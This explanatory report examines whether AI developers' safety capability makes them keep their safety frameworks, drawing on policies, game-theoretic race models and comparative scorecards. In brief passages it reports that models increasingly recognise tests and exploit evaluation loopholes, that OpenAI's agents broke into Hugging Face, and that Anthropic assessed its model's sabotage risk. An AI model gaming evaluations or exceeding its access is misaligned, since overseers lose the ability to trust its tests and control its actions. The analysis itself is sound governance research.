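# Does the ability to make AI safe lead developers to enforce their safety commitments?

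## What is being compared, and what counts as a fair test

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write text, produce software and carry out other tasks. The companies that train and release them, called developers, also study their risks. They test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it might act against the people it works for. Since 2023, several developers have published promises about what they will do if such tests reveal a danger. Some of these promises are expensive to keep, because a developer may have to hold back a finished model while a rival sells its own, or refuse a paying customer.

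Skill at safety work is different from willingness to keep safety commitments, so the developers who are best at safety work aren't necessarily the ones who keep their commitments. Much of the public evidence bears on only one of the two.

Safety capability is a developer's technical means of finding, measuring and reducing a model's dangers. It includes evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do), monitors, safeguards such as filters and access limits, and the staff who run them. A safety commitment is a developer's public statement of what it will or won't do for safety. Enforcement here means that the developer itself, rather than a regulator, applies its commitment to a model or customer when doing so requires it to give something up.

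Suppose a developer has a reliable test for whether a model helps novices make biological weapons, and a filter that blocks nearly all such help. It has promised not to release any model that gives such help until the filter is running. A new model fails the test. Adding the filter will take six weeks, but a competitor will launch in two. The developer releases the model immediately and adds the filter later. It had the safety capability but did not enforce the commitment it had made. An outsider could not have predicted that decision by studying the test and the filter.

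### How a safety framework works

Most of these commitments appear in safety frameworks, which are published policies that link levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve such policies and shows that most use much the same mechanisms.

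The developer first evaluates the model for a short list of dangers. It has to try hard to draw out everything the model can do, because a half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look safe. It then compares the results with a threshold, the level of capability or risk at which the framework requires action. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide.

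A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards. OpenAI requires them before release for a "High" model. For a "Critical" model, one that could open up a new kind of severe threat, it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans a release. The developer then decides whether to deploy the model. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed Anthropic to deploy a model if its capabilities were sufficiently far below the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold but the required safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment confirmed that the model needed no more. Finally, the developer reports on its tests and safeguards, usually in a system card published with the release.

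The first half of this sequence was visible in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a few days of internal evaluations of Astra, an upcoming model, together with expert assessments, led the company to conclude that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. OpenAI acted under its framework on that basis, without requiring proof that Astra had the capability.

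In most frameworks, the developer sets the threshold, runs the test, judges the result and makes the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer have the final word on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside the board, are told of the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the same risks. Outside checks of compliance remain limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

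### The main frameworks, the Seoul commitments and the law

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the earliest framework in September 2023. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (2026), differs fundamentally from those before February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic expressly does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if others don't. The policy also contains a competitor clause, which is a provision that lets a developer relax its requirements because of what rivals do. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

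OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It may soon be replaced. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version after its agents had broken into a widely used site for sharing AI models.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It has separate levels for misuse, the automation of machine-learning research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The Risk Management Framework of xAI, the developer of Grok, covers malicious use and loss of control and relies more than most on numerical benchmarks. Its opening describes thresholds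 and procedures that xAI "may utilize", which is weak wording for a commitment. According to METR's comparison, xAI's policy contains conditions for halting a release but not for halting development, while the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the time had both.

Published safety frameworks multiplied after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories, later joined by four more companies, agreed to adopt protocols for evaluating their models for severe risks and reducing those risks. By December 2025 METR could find twelve published frameworks, so many of the twenty signatories had not published one.

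The Seoul pledge was voluntary, but California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and is backed by a civil penalty. Because the developer must comply with its framework, breaking a promise in it is a breach of law. The framework must describe how the developer approaches a set list of subjects, including the thresholds for catastrophic risk. The developer largely decides what to promise on each subject, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less.

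Two developers have kept their legal compliance documents separate from their older frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices meet California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses Senate Bill 53 in separate compliance frameworks, and Anthropic (2026) described its main policy as voluntary when announcing version 3.0. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports a criticism by Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its main policy and contains no binding commitments on models used inside the company. If he is right, a developer could break a promise in its better-known policy without breaking the law.

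### Four ways in which enforcement can fail

A developer can ignore its rule, read it narrowly, rewrite it, or find that it never had a tool to carry it out. Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy, available on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026), includes a small example of each.

Some of Anthropic's evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model reason step by step before it answers. Those techniques were well known and the staff could have used them, so this is a rule that people did not carry out. It is unclear from the review whether the cause was haste or oversight. Anthropic had also replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing autonomy. The policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment before any such change, but Anthropic read it as allowing the change without one. Another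 round of evaluations finished three days after the three-month deadline. The new edition of the policy extended the interval to six months.

The fourth lapse differs from the others because Anthropic lacked the technical ability to meet the requirement, however committed it was. The policy had called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin to show that a model could grow considerably and still stay below the danger level. In one area, Anthropic's evaluations were not designed to establish that margin and its techniques could not predict it with any confidence, so it relied on observation and rough estimates.

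These lapses were all minor, and Anthropic judged that none added more than minimal risk, though it was assessing its own conduct. How the lapses are classified matters more than the lapses themselves. Ignoring a rule, reading it narrowly or rewriting it is a failure of will, because the developer could have followed the rule but didn't, while lacking a necessary tool is a failure of ability.

A lack of ability and a lack of will are not always easy to separate. A developer can rewrite a commitment for honest reasons. Anthropic said it lengthened the interval between tests because testing every three months had pushed its teams to test often rather than well, which is plausible. A rewrite suggests a lack of will mainly when the old wording was about to become a burden to the developer. A developer can also lack a tool because management declined to pay for it, which is an earlier failure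 of will.

Narrow reading is the hardest to catch because loose wording allows it. OpenAI's framework asks for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 revision, objects that the safeguards sections set no level of assurance and so are not much of a commitment. Under such a standard, a developer can approve almost any safeguard without breaking a rule.

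### Three conditions of a fair test

An episode can show whether a developer is willing to enforce its commitments only if an adequate tool existed, a commitment applied, and enforcing it meant giving something up.

The need for an adequate tool follows from the scaling buffer. If nobody could have measured the danger or built the safeguard in time, a lapse doesn't show whether the developer was willing to keep its commitment. It is getting harder to establish that an adequate tool existed. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. In February 2026 Anthropic conceded that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so depended on more subjective judgement than it would like.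 It published a report on the risk of sabotage by its model anyway, without claiming that the model had crossed the threshold.

It often takes more than looking up a commitment to tell whether it applied. The statement has to be a promise in the first place. Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned improvements, as "not hard commitments", so missing one is not a broken promise in the sense needed here. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the whole policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. That goes a little too far, since the policy contains firm undertakings, such as a Risk Report every three to six months.

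The threshold must also have been crossed, and this can be unclear. Anthropic's policy treats the research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, in which Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner observes that both statements can be true. But several of the policy's duties begin with a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses this threshold, so readers could disagree about whether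 those duties have begun.

Restraint without a commitment also fails the condition. Later that month, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* reported that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei described the delay as proactive and denied that any incident had prompted it. The delay is evidence of caution, and it may have been expensive. But because he did not present it as something the policy required, it is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would obey a rule it had come to regret.

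Keeping a safety commitment counts as enforcement, rather than routine, only if the developer gives up something to do it, such as revenue, time or computing power. Constantin, for example, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of compute. The developer must also have been able to avoid the sacrifice. Mowshowitz accepts that several of Anthropic's cautious decisions required large sacrifices, but he suspects that other considerations left it no choice in some of them. A company that delays a model because it is short of computing power has given up nothing for safety, even if it presents the delay as a safety measure.

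When a model passes its tests, the framework permits its release. A developer that would keep its word whatever the consequences and one that would drop it at the first inconvenience would then both release the model. If the release is certain under both hypotheses, an observer who began with even odds between them still has even odds afterwards.

Suppose a developer can wait six weeks for a filter or release at once. In this invented example, a willing developer waits nine times in ten and an unwilling one twice in ten. Starting from even odds, seeing the developer wait raises the probability that it is willing to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82 percent. Seeing it release at once lowers the probability to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 11 percent. One such episode is stronger evidence of whether a developer is willing than any number of clean passes. The exception is a pass that the developer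 got by weakening the test, because how it built the test is evidence too.

The same reasoning applies, less strongly, when a model crosses a threshold and the safeguards are ready. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. Those companies did what a framework requires. How much willingness this took depends on how much of a burden the safeguards were, and safety capability reduces that burden. A developer that already has a working filter never faces the six-week wait. It can keep every promise for years without sacrificing much, and its record will look the same as that of a developer that would have kept its promises even if doing so had required a large sacrifice.

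## Incentive models: why an able developer may still not enforce

A developer with a working filter avoids the six-week wait, so safety capability makes a commitment easier to keep. Whether that is enough for the developer to keep it depends on what the developer would lose by breaking it. Economists and game theorists have built several relevant models. They use assumed numbers and none closely describes a real company, but they help distinguish changes that would lead a developer to keep its commitment from changes that only appear to.

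### A decision rule

Take a developer that looks only at money. Its new model has crossed a threshold, the safeguard it promised isn't ready, and it must either wait or release. It enforces its commitment if

p·L·a + F + r ≥ D

Here p is the probability that an early release causes harm the safeguard would have prevented. L is the size of that harm in dollars, and a is the share of it the developer would bear, for instance through lawsuits. F is the penalty the developer can expect for breaking the commitment, r is the value of the reputation it would lose, and D is the cost of the delay.

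A developer that is more capable at safety has safeguards ready sooner, which lowers D, and has better evaluations, which make its estimate of p more precise. Safety capability does not change a or F, which depend on courts, legislators and contracts.

In a hypothetical example, a six-week delay costs a developer $50M a week, or $300M in all. The chance of serious harm is 1 percent, the harm would total $20B, and the developer would bear 5 percent of it. F and r are zero. The developer's own expected loss from the harm is 0.01 × $20B × 0.05, or $10M. This is less than the $300M cost of the delay, so the developer releases the model.

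| Case | Developer's expected loss if it releases | Cost of delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10M | $300M | Release |
| Better tools halve the delay | $10M | $150M | Release |
| Full liability (a = 100%) | $200M | $300M | Release |
| Better tools and full liability | $200M | $150M | Wait |

Once better tools have halved the delay, waiting costs $150M and prevents $200M of expected harm, so society as a whole would benefit from it. The developer still releases, because it would bear only $10M of that harm.

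Better tools could make the developer wait even without penalties or lost reputation, but at $50M a week, they would have to shorten the delay to about a day and a half. More realistically, better tools would reduce the penalties or lost reputation needed, from $290M to $140M.

The effect of better evaluations is harder to predict. A test that raised the estimate of p from 1 to 30 percent would be enough to change the developer's decision, but one that showed the danger to be a tenth of what everyone feared would give the developer more reason to release.

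The low value of a is the most realistic part of the example. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note that the harms of AI are likely to fall on people other than the developer and its customers, and that a large enough harm would exceed what a company or its insurer could pay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

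A developer may bear only part of the cost of a harm, even when the harm falls on a paying customer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells one language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency pays for the mistake. The agencies will pay more for a safer model, but they bargain over the fee, so the provider collects only part of the value of its safety work and may do too little of it. Tsoy's analysis covers only everyday errors like this one. In a catastrophe, most victims would have no contract with the provider or the businesses it sells to, so the provider would presumably collect an even smaller share of the value of preventing it.

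### How a race raises the cost of waiting

D also depends on what rivals do during the six weeks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published a decade before the first safety framework, presents a simple model of this. In it, n teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

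A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Nobody in this model lacks the means to be safe. Any team can choose s = 1, so all the risk comes from incentives.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s·e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and then the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. Each team therefore chooses s = µ/(e·n), where the two effects balance, or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With two teams, maximum enmity and µ = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75 and the chance of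 disaster is 25 percent. With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent.

The risk is higher when teams know more about capabilities. It rises to 50 percent if each of the two teams knows only its own capability, and to about 52 percent if both capabilities are public. When capabilities are public and enmity is at its maximum, the runner-up will try to overtake the leader as long as this leaves it any chance of success. To do so, it must set its safety below the leader's by more than the leader's lead. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to the size of its lead, so a lead of 0.3 means a 70 percent chance of disaster.

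Armstrong and colleagues include no term for safety capability, but one is easy to add. Suppose that better tools, available to every team, halve how much each unit of safety slows a team. The score becomes c − s/2, which is equivalent to doubling µ to 3. In the two-team example, the risk then falls from 25 percent to zero when no team knows any capability, including its own, from 50 to about 15 percent when each team knows only its own, and from 52 to about 30 percent when all capabilities are public. Better tools therefore make the teams more careful in this model, but they help least when teams know each other's capabilities.

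Developers publish much about their models' abilities in system cards, so it matters whether the result about information holds generally. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, think it depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, while Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. When luck matters a great deal, cutting corners raises the chance of winning too little to justify the risk of an accident, and the race is safe whatever the teams know. Public information becomes the most dangerous condition only when the race is highly decisive.

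They also point out that leading AI companies publish results on capabilities and still invest heavily in safety research, contrary to the 2013 prediction. This is a fair objection to a model in which close rivals abandon safety. But research spending is evidence of a company's ability to make AI safe rather than of its willingness to enforce its safety commitments.

A developer may be pushed to race because waiting would leave it worse off and because it bears only a small share of the harm. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure these two pressures separately. In the paper, three developers race from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. They need 18 months when racing and would need 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research. In the main scenario,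 racing carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Removing the commercial prize for arriving first, while each developer still bore only its own part of the danger, would close over 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, it would close 69 percent of the gap.

These figures should be discounted somewhat. The prize's share is smaller when it is removed second rather than first, and the averages over both orders are 65 and 44 percent. Gan also assumes how fast the developers race and then attributes to the prize whatever speed the other forces don't account for, so its large share is partly a result of the model's design.

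Gan's calculations also apply to safety capability. Requiring every developer to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety research, up from 5 percent, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent. Coordination on speed lowers it to 4.1 percent. One developer slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way. This is a problem for pause commitments, since a developer that keeps one bears all the losses from the delay and gets only part of the safety benefit.

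A little experimental evidence suggests that people respond to rivals in roughly this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often players chose the unsafe option, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict it either. The researchers had registered both effects as hypotheses in advance. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had done so in the previous round and, less reliably, if they were behind.

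Those last patterns emerged only from exploratory analysis after the experiment, and players in a game may behave differently from executives with legal advice. Still, the experiment fits a version of the decision rule in which D changes with the rival's behaviour and outweighs the other terms.

### Spending a safety gain on performance

A developer can also offset a safety gain without breaking any promise. Robert Trager and four co-authors modelled this in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation, the group that turned the model into an interactive tool, presents the problem as a puzzle in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. In the puzzle, researchers discover a cheap way to make many AI systems safe and every company learns it, but a few years later the systems in use are as risky as before.

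The explanation is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risk once an activity becomes safer. Each developer trades off safety against performance, and a safety breakthrough lets it build either the same system more safely or a more powerful system at the old level of risk. If a rival is close behind, the developer has a reason to use at least part of the gain to improve performance. In a hypothetical example, a new filter cuts a model's chance of causing serious harm from 2 percent to 1 percent. The developer then releases a stronger model that, even with the filter, has a 2 percent chance of causing serious harm.

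The safety gain isn't always lost. For some companies, more performance is already prohibitively expensive, so a safety advance lowers the risk. These may be the least careful companies, because a careful one has held performance back and can still increase it. The gains from small advances are therefore the most likely to be lost, while very large advances still help. Modeling Cooperation also describes a case in which an advance raises total risk, but considers it highly unlikely in practice.

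For the same reason, it is hard to improve safety by supporting the careful companies. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers don't reliably promote safety when those developers are only slightly more careful than their competitors.

Judging developers by their compliance can be misleading. A developer that installs the safeguard its framework requires, then releases a more dangerous model with that safeguard in place, has enforced its commitment as written. Its safety capability has also grown, but the public may be no safer.

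### Promises that were sincere when made

The decision rule describes a developer's choice when it must either keep or break a promise. Developers made most of their promises earlier, when no model was near a threshold and keeping them required little. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained why a plan that is best at the outset can be one its maker will later want to abandon, a problem now known as time inconsistency.

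In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for dams. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once the houses are standing, it will be sensible to protect them, so they build on the flood plain and the government builds the dams.

In the formal version, a policymaker chooses a policy in each of two periods, and the public's decision in the first period depends partly on what it expects in the second. By the second period, that decision has been made, so the policymaker ignores how the later policy influenced it. The best plan at the outset takes that influence into account, so it matches the policymaker's later choice only if the later policy has no effect on the earlier decision or the effect makes no difference to the outcome. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness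 isn't the cause, since the policymaker may weigh the whole future correctly at every step.

A safety commitment has the same structure. Much of its benefit comes early, when engineers join the company because of it, customers sign contracts, and legislators hold off on regulation. Suppose those benefits are worth $100M, and there is a 20 percent chance that the developer will have to act on the promise under the terms of the first example, at a net cost of $290M. The expected cost is $58M, so an honest developer would make the promise and intend to keep it. But if it does have to act, that same developer already has the $100M and saves $290M by breaking the promise.

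Kydland and Prescott's remedy is to take away the later choice. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reserves the word "commitment" for cases where an actor binds itself, so that going back would be impossible or would leave it significantly worse off. Many safety commitments would not meet that definition, because the company that made them can amend them. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), AI companies revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally, and when one company weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow.

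Hermle and Leicht (2024) argued in *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* that a company at the frontier needs enormous sums from investors and suppliers of computing power, who have to justify the spending. These backers would not keep funding a company that seemed likely to leave an expensive model unreleased for reasons beyond legal liability, so companies that put anything above profit would fall behind or change. Since no outsider can compel a company to follow its own safety framework, they predicted that companies would easily discard these frameworks once they became inconvenient.

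Hermle and Leicht expected the same of unusual corporate structures. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, AI founders who distrusted the profit motive had adopted some of the most ambitious "prosocial" governance arrangements. Hermle and Leicht pointed to November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft came close to taking over most of OpenAI's staff and computing power within hours, and Altman later returned.

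But they made an exception for technical safety work. Making a model more predictable and more responsive to instructions also makes it a better product, so companies have commercial reasons to fund this work. On this view, the profit motive can make the same company excellent at safety research and unreliable about keeping its promises.

### Why a developer might keep its word anyway

Every example so far has set r, the lost reputation, at zero, which is probably the assumption most in need of correction. At the starting point of the first example, the developer would wait if breaking its promise cost it $290M in lost business, less than six weeks of the revenue at stake. Losing a few large customers would be enough to reach that figure.

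Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, set out the ordinary commercial case for safety. Customers who prefer safe products pay less for unsafe ones, and a failure damages the company's reputation and invites lawsuits and burdensome regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years should take all this into account. It also has to listen to its employees, because many of them care about the effects of what they build and skilled researchers are scarce.

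A company that drops a published framework also has to explain itself to the people who relied on it. If it used the framework to attract customers or investors, it may face claims that it misled them. Disbanding the teams that carry out the framework is harder than deleting a paragraph from a website.

Askell and colleagues also question the size of D. Being first isn't always an advantage, and later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They say their analysis of races covers the more pessimistic scenarios, and they warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

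They nonetheless doubt that the usual incentives are strong enough in AI. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model and so can't reward it, and the companies themselves may misjudge it. If progress is very fast, a developer's long relationship with customers and regulators becomes more like a single round, in which it has little to gain from a good reputation. They suggest that drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and the market already make them bear more of the cost of failure.

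A developer that trusts its rival to keep its safety commitments may keep its own, but only if it would earn less by being the only one to break them. Suppose two developers each earn $300M if both keep their commitments and $150M if both break them. If only one keeps them, it earns $100M and the other earns $400M. With these invented figures, each developer earns more by breaking its commitments, whatever the other does. Now suppose customers and staff punish a lone breaker, so that it earns $250M instead of $400M. A developer can then expect to earn more by keeping its commitments if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

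A competitor clause makes some sense because it limits what a developer can lose by being the only one to keep its word. But it also releases the developer from its commitment in the race where it would lose the most by keeping it.

Formal work on voluntary commitments supports the same conclusion. In the model of *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), developers choose freely whether to pledge to act safely, and either their peers or an institution sanctions those who break their pledge. This produces good outcomes across the short races studied and avoids the harm of punishing all risk-taking alike. Because the model includes sanctions by design, the result supports promises with a positive F but provides little reassurance about promises without one.

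### What each view predicts

If Hermle and Leicht are right, developers keep their safety commitments while doing so requires little sacrifice, then rewrite them shortly before the commitments would constrain them. When one developer relaxes its rules, its rivals will probably follow. Strong safety research should make little difference unless it has made a safeguard so quick to install that it causes no delay. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in 2026 seems to support their view, though much depends on when and why it happened.

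The commercial case predicts that developers will keep some expensive promises, mainly those that customers, staff or regulators can check. It also predicts more breaches where they are hard to detect, such as in a company's internal use of a model before release. There, practice could diverge from written policy for years, which organisation theorists call decoupling. When a breach becomes public, the developer should lose customers or employees. If it loses nothing, r is close to zero after all.

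Under risk compensation, by contrast, developers would add safeguards, improve their scores and meet their own requirements while releasing more dangerous models. A scorecard that counts safeguards would still show steady progress.

Safety capability itself could make developers more willing to keep promises that hurt their business, but only if it affected something besides D and the estimate of p. It might do so through people, if the researchers who build the safeguards can make it damaging for managers to ignore them. In that case, the developers with the strongest safety teams should hold back more often than their rivals when the delay and the revenue at stake are the same.

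## Scores that compare developers

Developers rarely face the same delay with the same revenue at stake, so researchers have scored them on what is easier to observe, such as their public disclosures, the wording of their safety frameworks and the behaviour of their models. The scores mostly agree on which companies lead, but what a lead means depends on what the researchers counted.

### Disclosure under the White House commitments

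In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from AI companies. These ranged from attacking their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) to supporting research on problems such as climate change and cancer. Seven companies signed in July, eight more in September, and Apple a year later.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores these 16 companies on published evidence that they kept their promises. It breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. A company earns a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, show it has met.

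The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), and Apple lowest, with four (13 percent). The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. This appears to support the idea that the technically strongest companies are also the most willing to keep their promises.

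The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. Wang and colleagues looked for cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) therefore averaged a little over 50 percent.

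A zero could mean that a company left its weights unprotected or that it protected them without publishing the details. Companies have security reasons for saying little about their defences, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, they hadn't promised to publish anything. Wang and colleagues also excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly out of fairness, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. Some commitments also fitted the signatories poorly, since a company that mostly uses other people's models, for example, has few weights to guard.

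High scores are also hard to interpret, because several of the indicators cover steps a large company can take without delaying a product, such as supporting education programmes or paying outsiders who report security flaws. It's also doubtful how often the commitments applied. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Wang and colleagues want companies to clarify whether they did anything they wouldn't have done anyway. OpenAI's 83 percent is good evidence that it documents its safety work, but very weak evidence of what it would do if a model were finished and a safeguard were missing.

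### The wording of safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the promises in 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

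The scores look dismal partly because those older industries have had decades to develop their practices, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. Their comparison of AI companies with one another is more useful. They calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion. This "peer ceiling" is 54 percent, triple the median. Any company could reach it using only what it or its competitors have already written.

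| Part of the framework | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% | 22 |

These gaps help a little in telling whether developers are unable or unwilling to do better. In risk analysis and evaluation, even a company that copied every rival's best practice would score only 39 percent. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Such low scores across the whole field may mean that developers don't yet know how to do this work.

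Governance measures, such as appointing an executive responsible for risk or giving internal auditors a role, don't require a scientific breakthrough. Yet the median score for having such an executive was zero, and only Anthropic described a similar position in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, while risk analysis may need practices that are still in development. If so, a lack of technical means is a poor explanation for the largest gap in the table. The low scores are evidence of reluctance, but not proof, because some companies may have these arrangements and leave them out of their frameworks.

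The study provides no evidence on whether developers kept their commitments. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they caution that a documented commitment may not reflect practice. They do show why compliance is hard to check. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pauses in development, so an observer has almost no basis for saying that a developer broke such a commitment.

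Counts of breaches tend to make the developers with the most precise frameworks look the least reliable. Anthropic's three-day delay in finishing a round of evaluations counts as a lapse only because its policy set a deadline. The same delay would not count against a developer that had promised to test "as appropriate."

Vague wording also weakens the law. California can fine large developers up to $1M each time they violate their own frameworks, but according to Stelling and colleagues it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. Even if a $1M fine were certain, it would do little to persuade the developer in the hypothetical six-week delay, who needed another $290M of expected loss before it would wait.

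### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index*. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains. The panel included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Robert Trager, who led the work on risk compensation. The panel used public documents, test results and survey answers, with a cut-off of 3 June 2026. Each reviewer decided how to weigh the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

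| Developer | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance and Accountability | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
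| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic leads in five of the six domains. OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment because of its broader set of evaluations and more varied outside testing, although the difference is too small to show in the letter grades. Every developer scores badly on Existential Safety, which concerns controlling AI systems powerful enough to threaten humanity.

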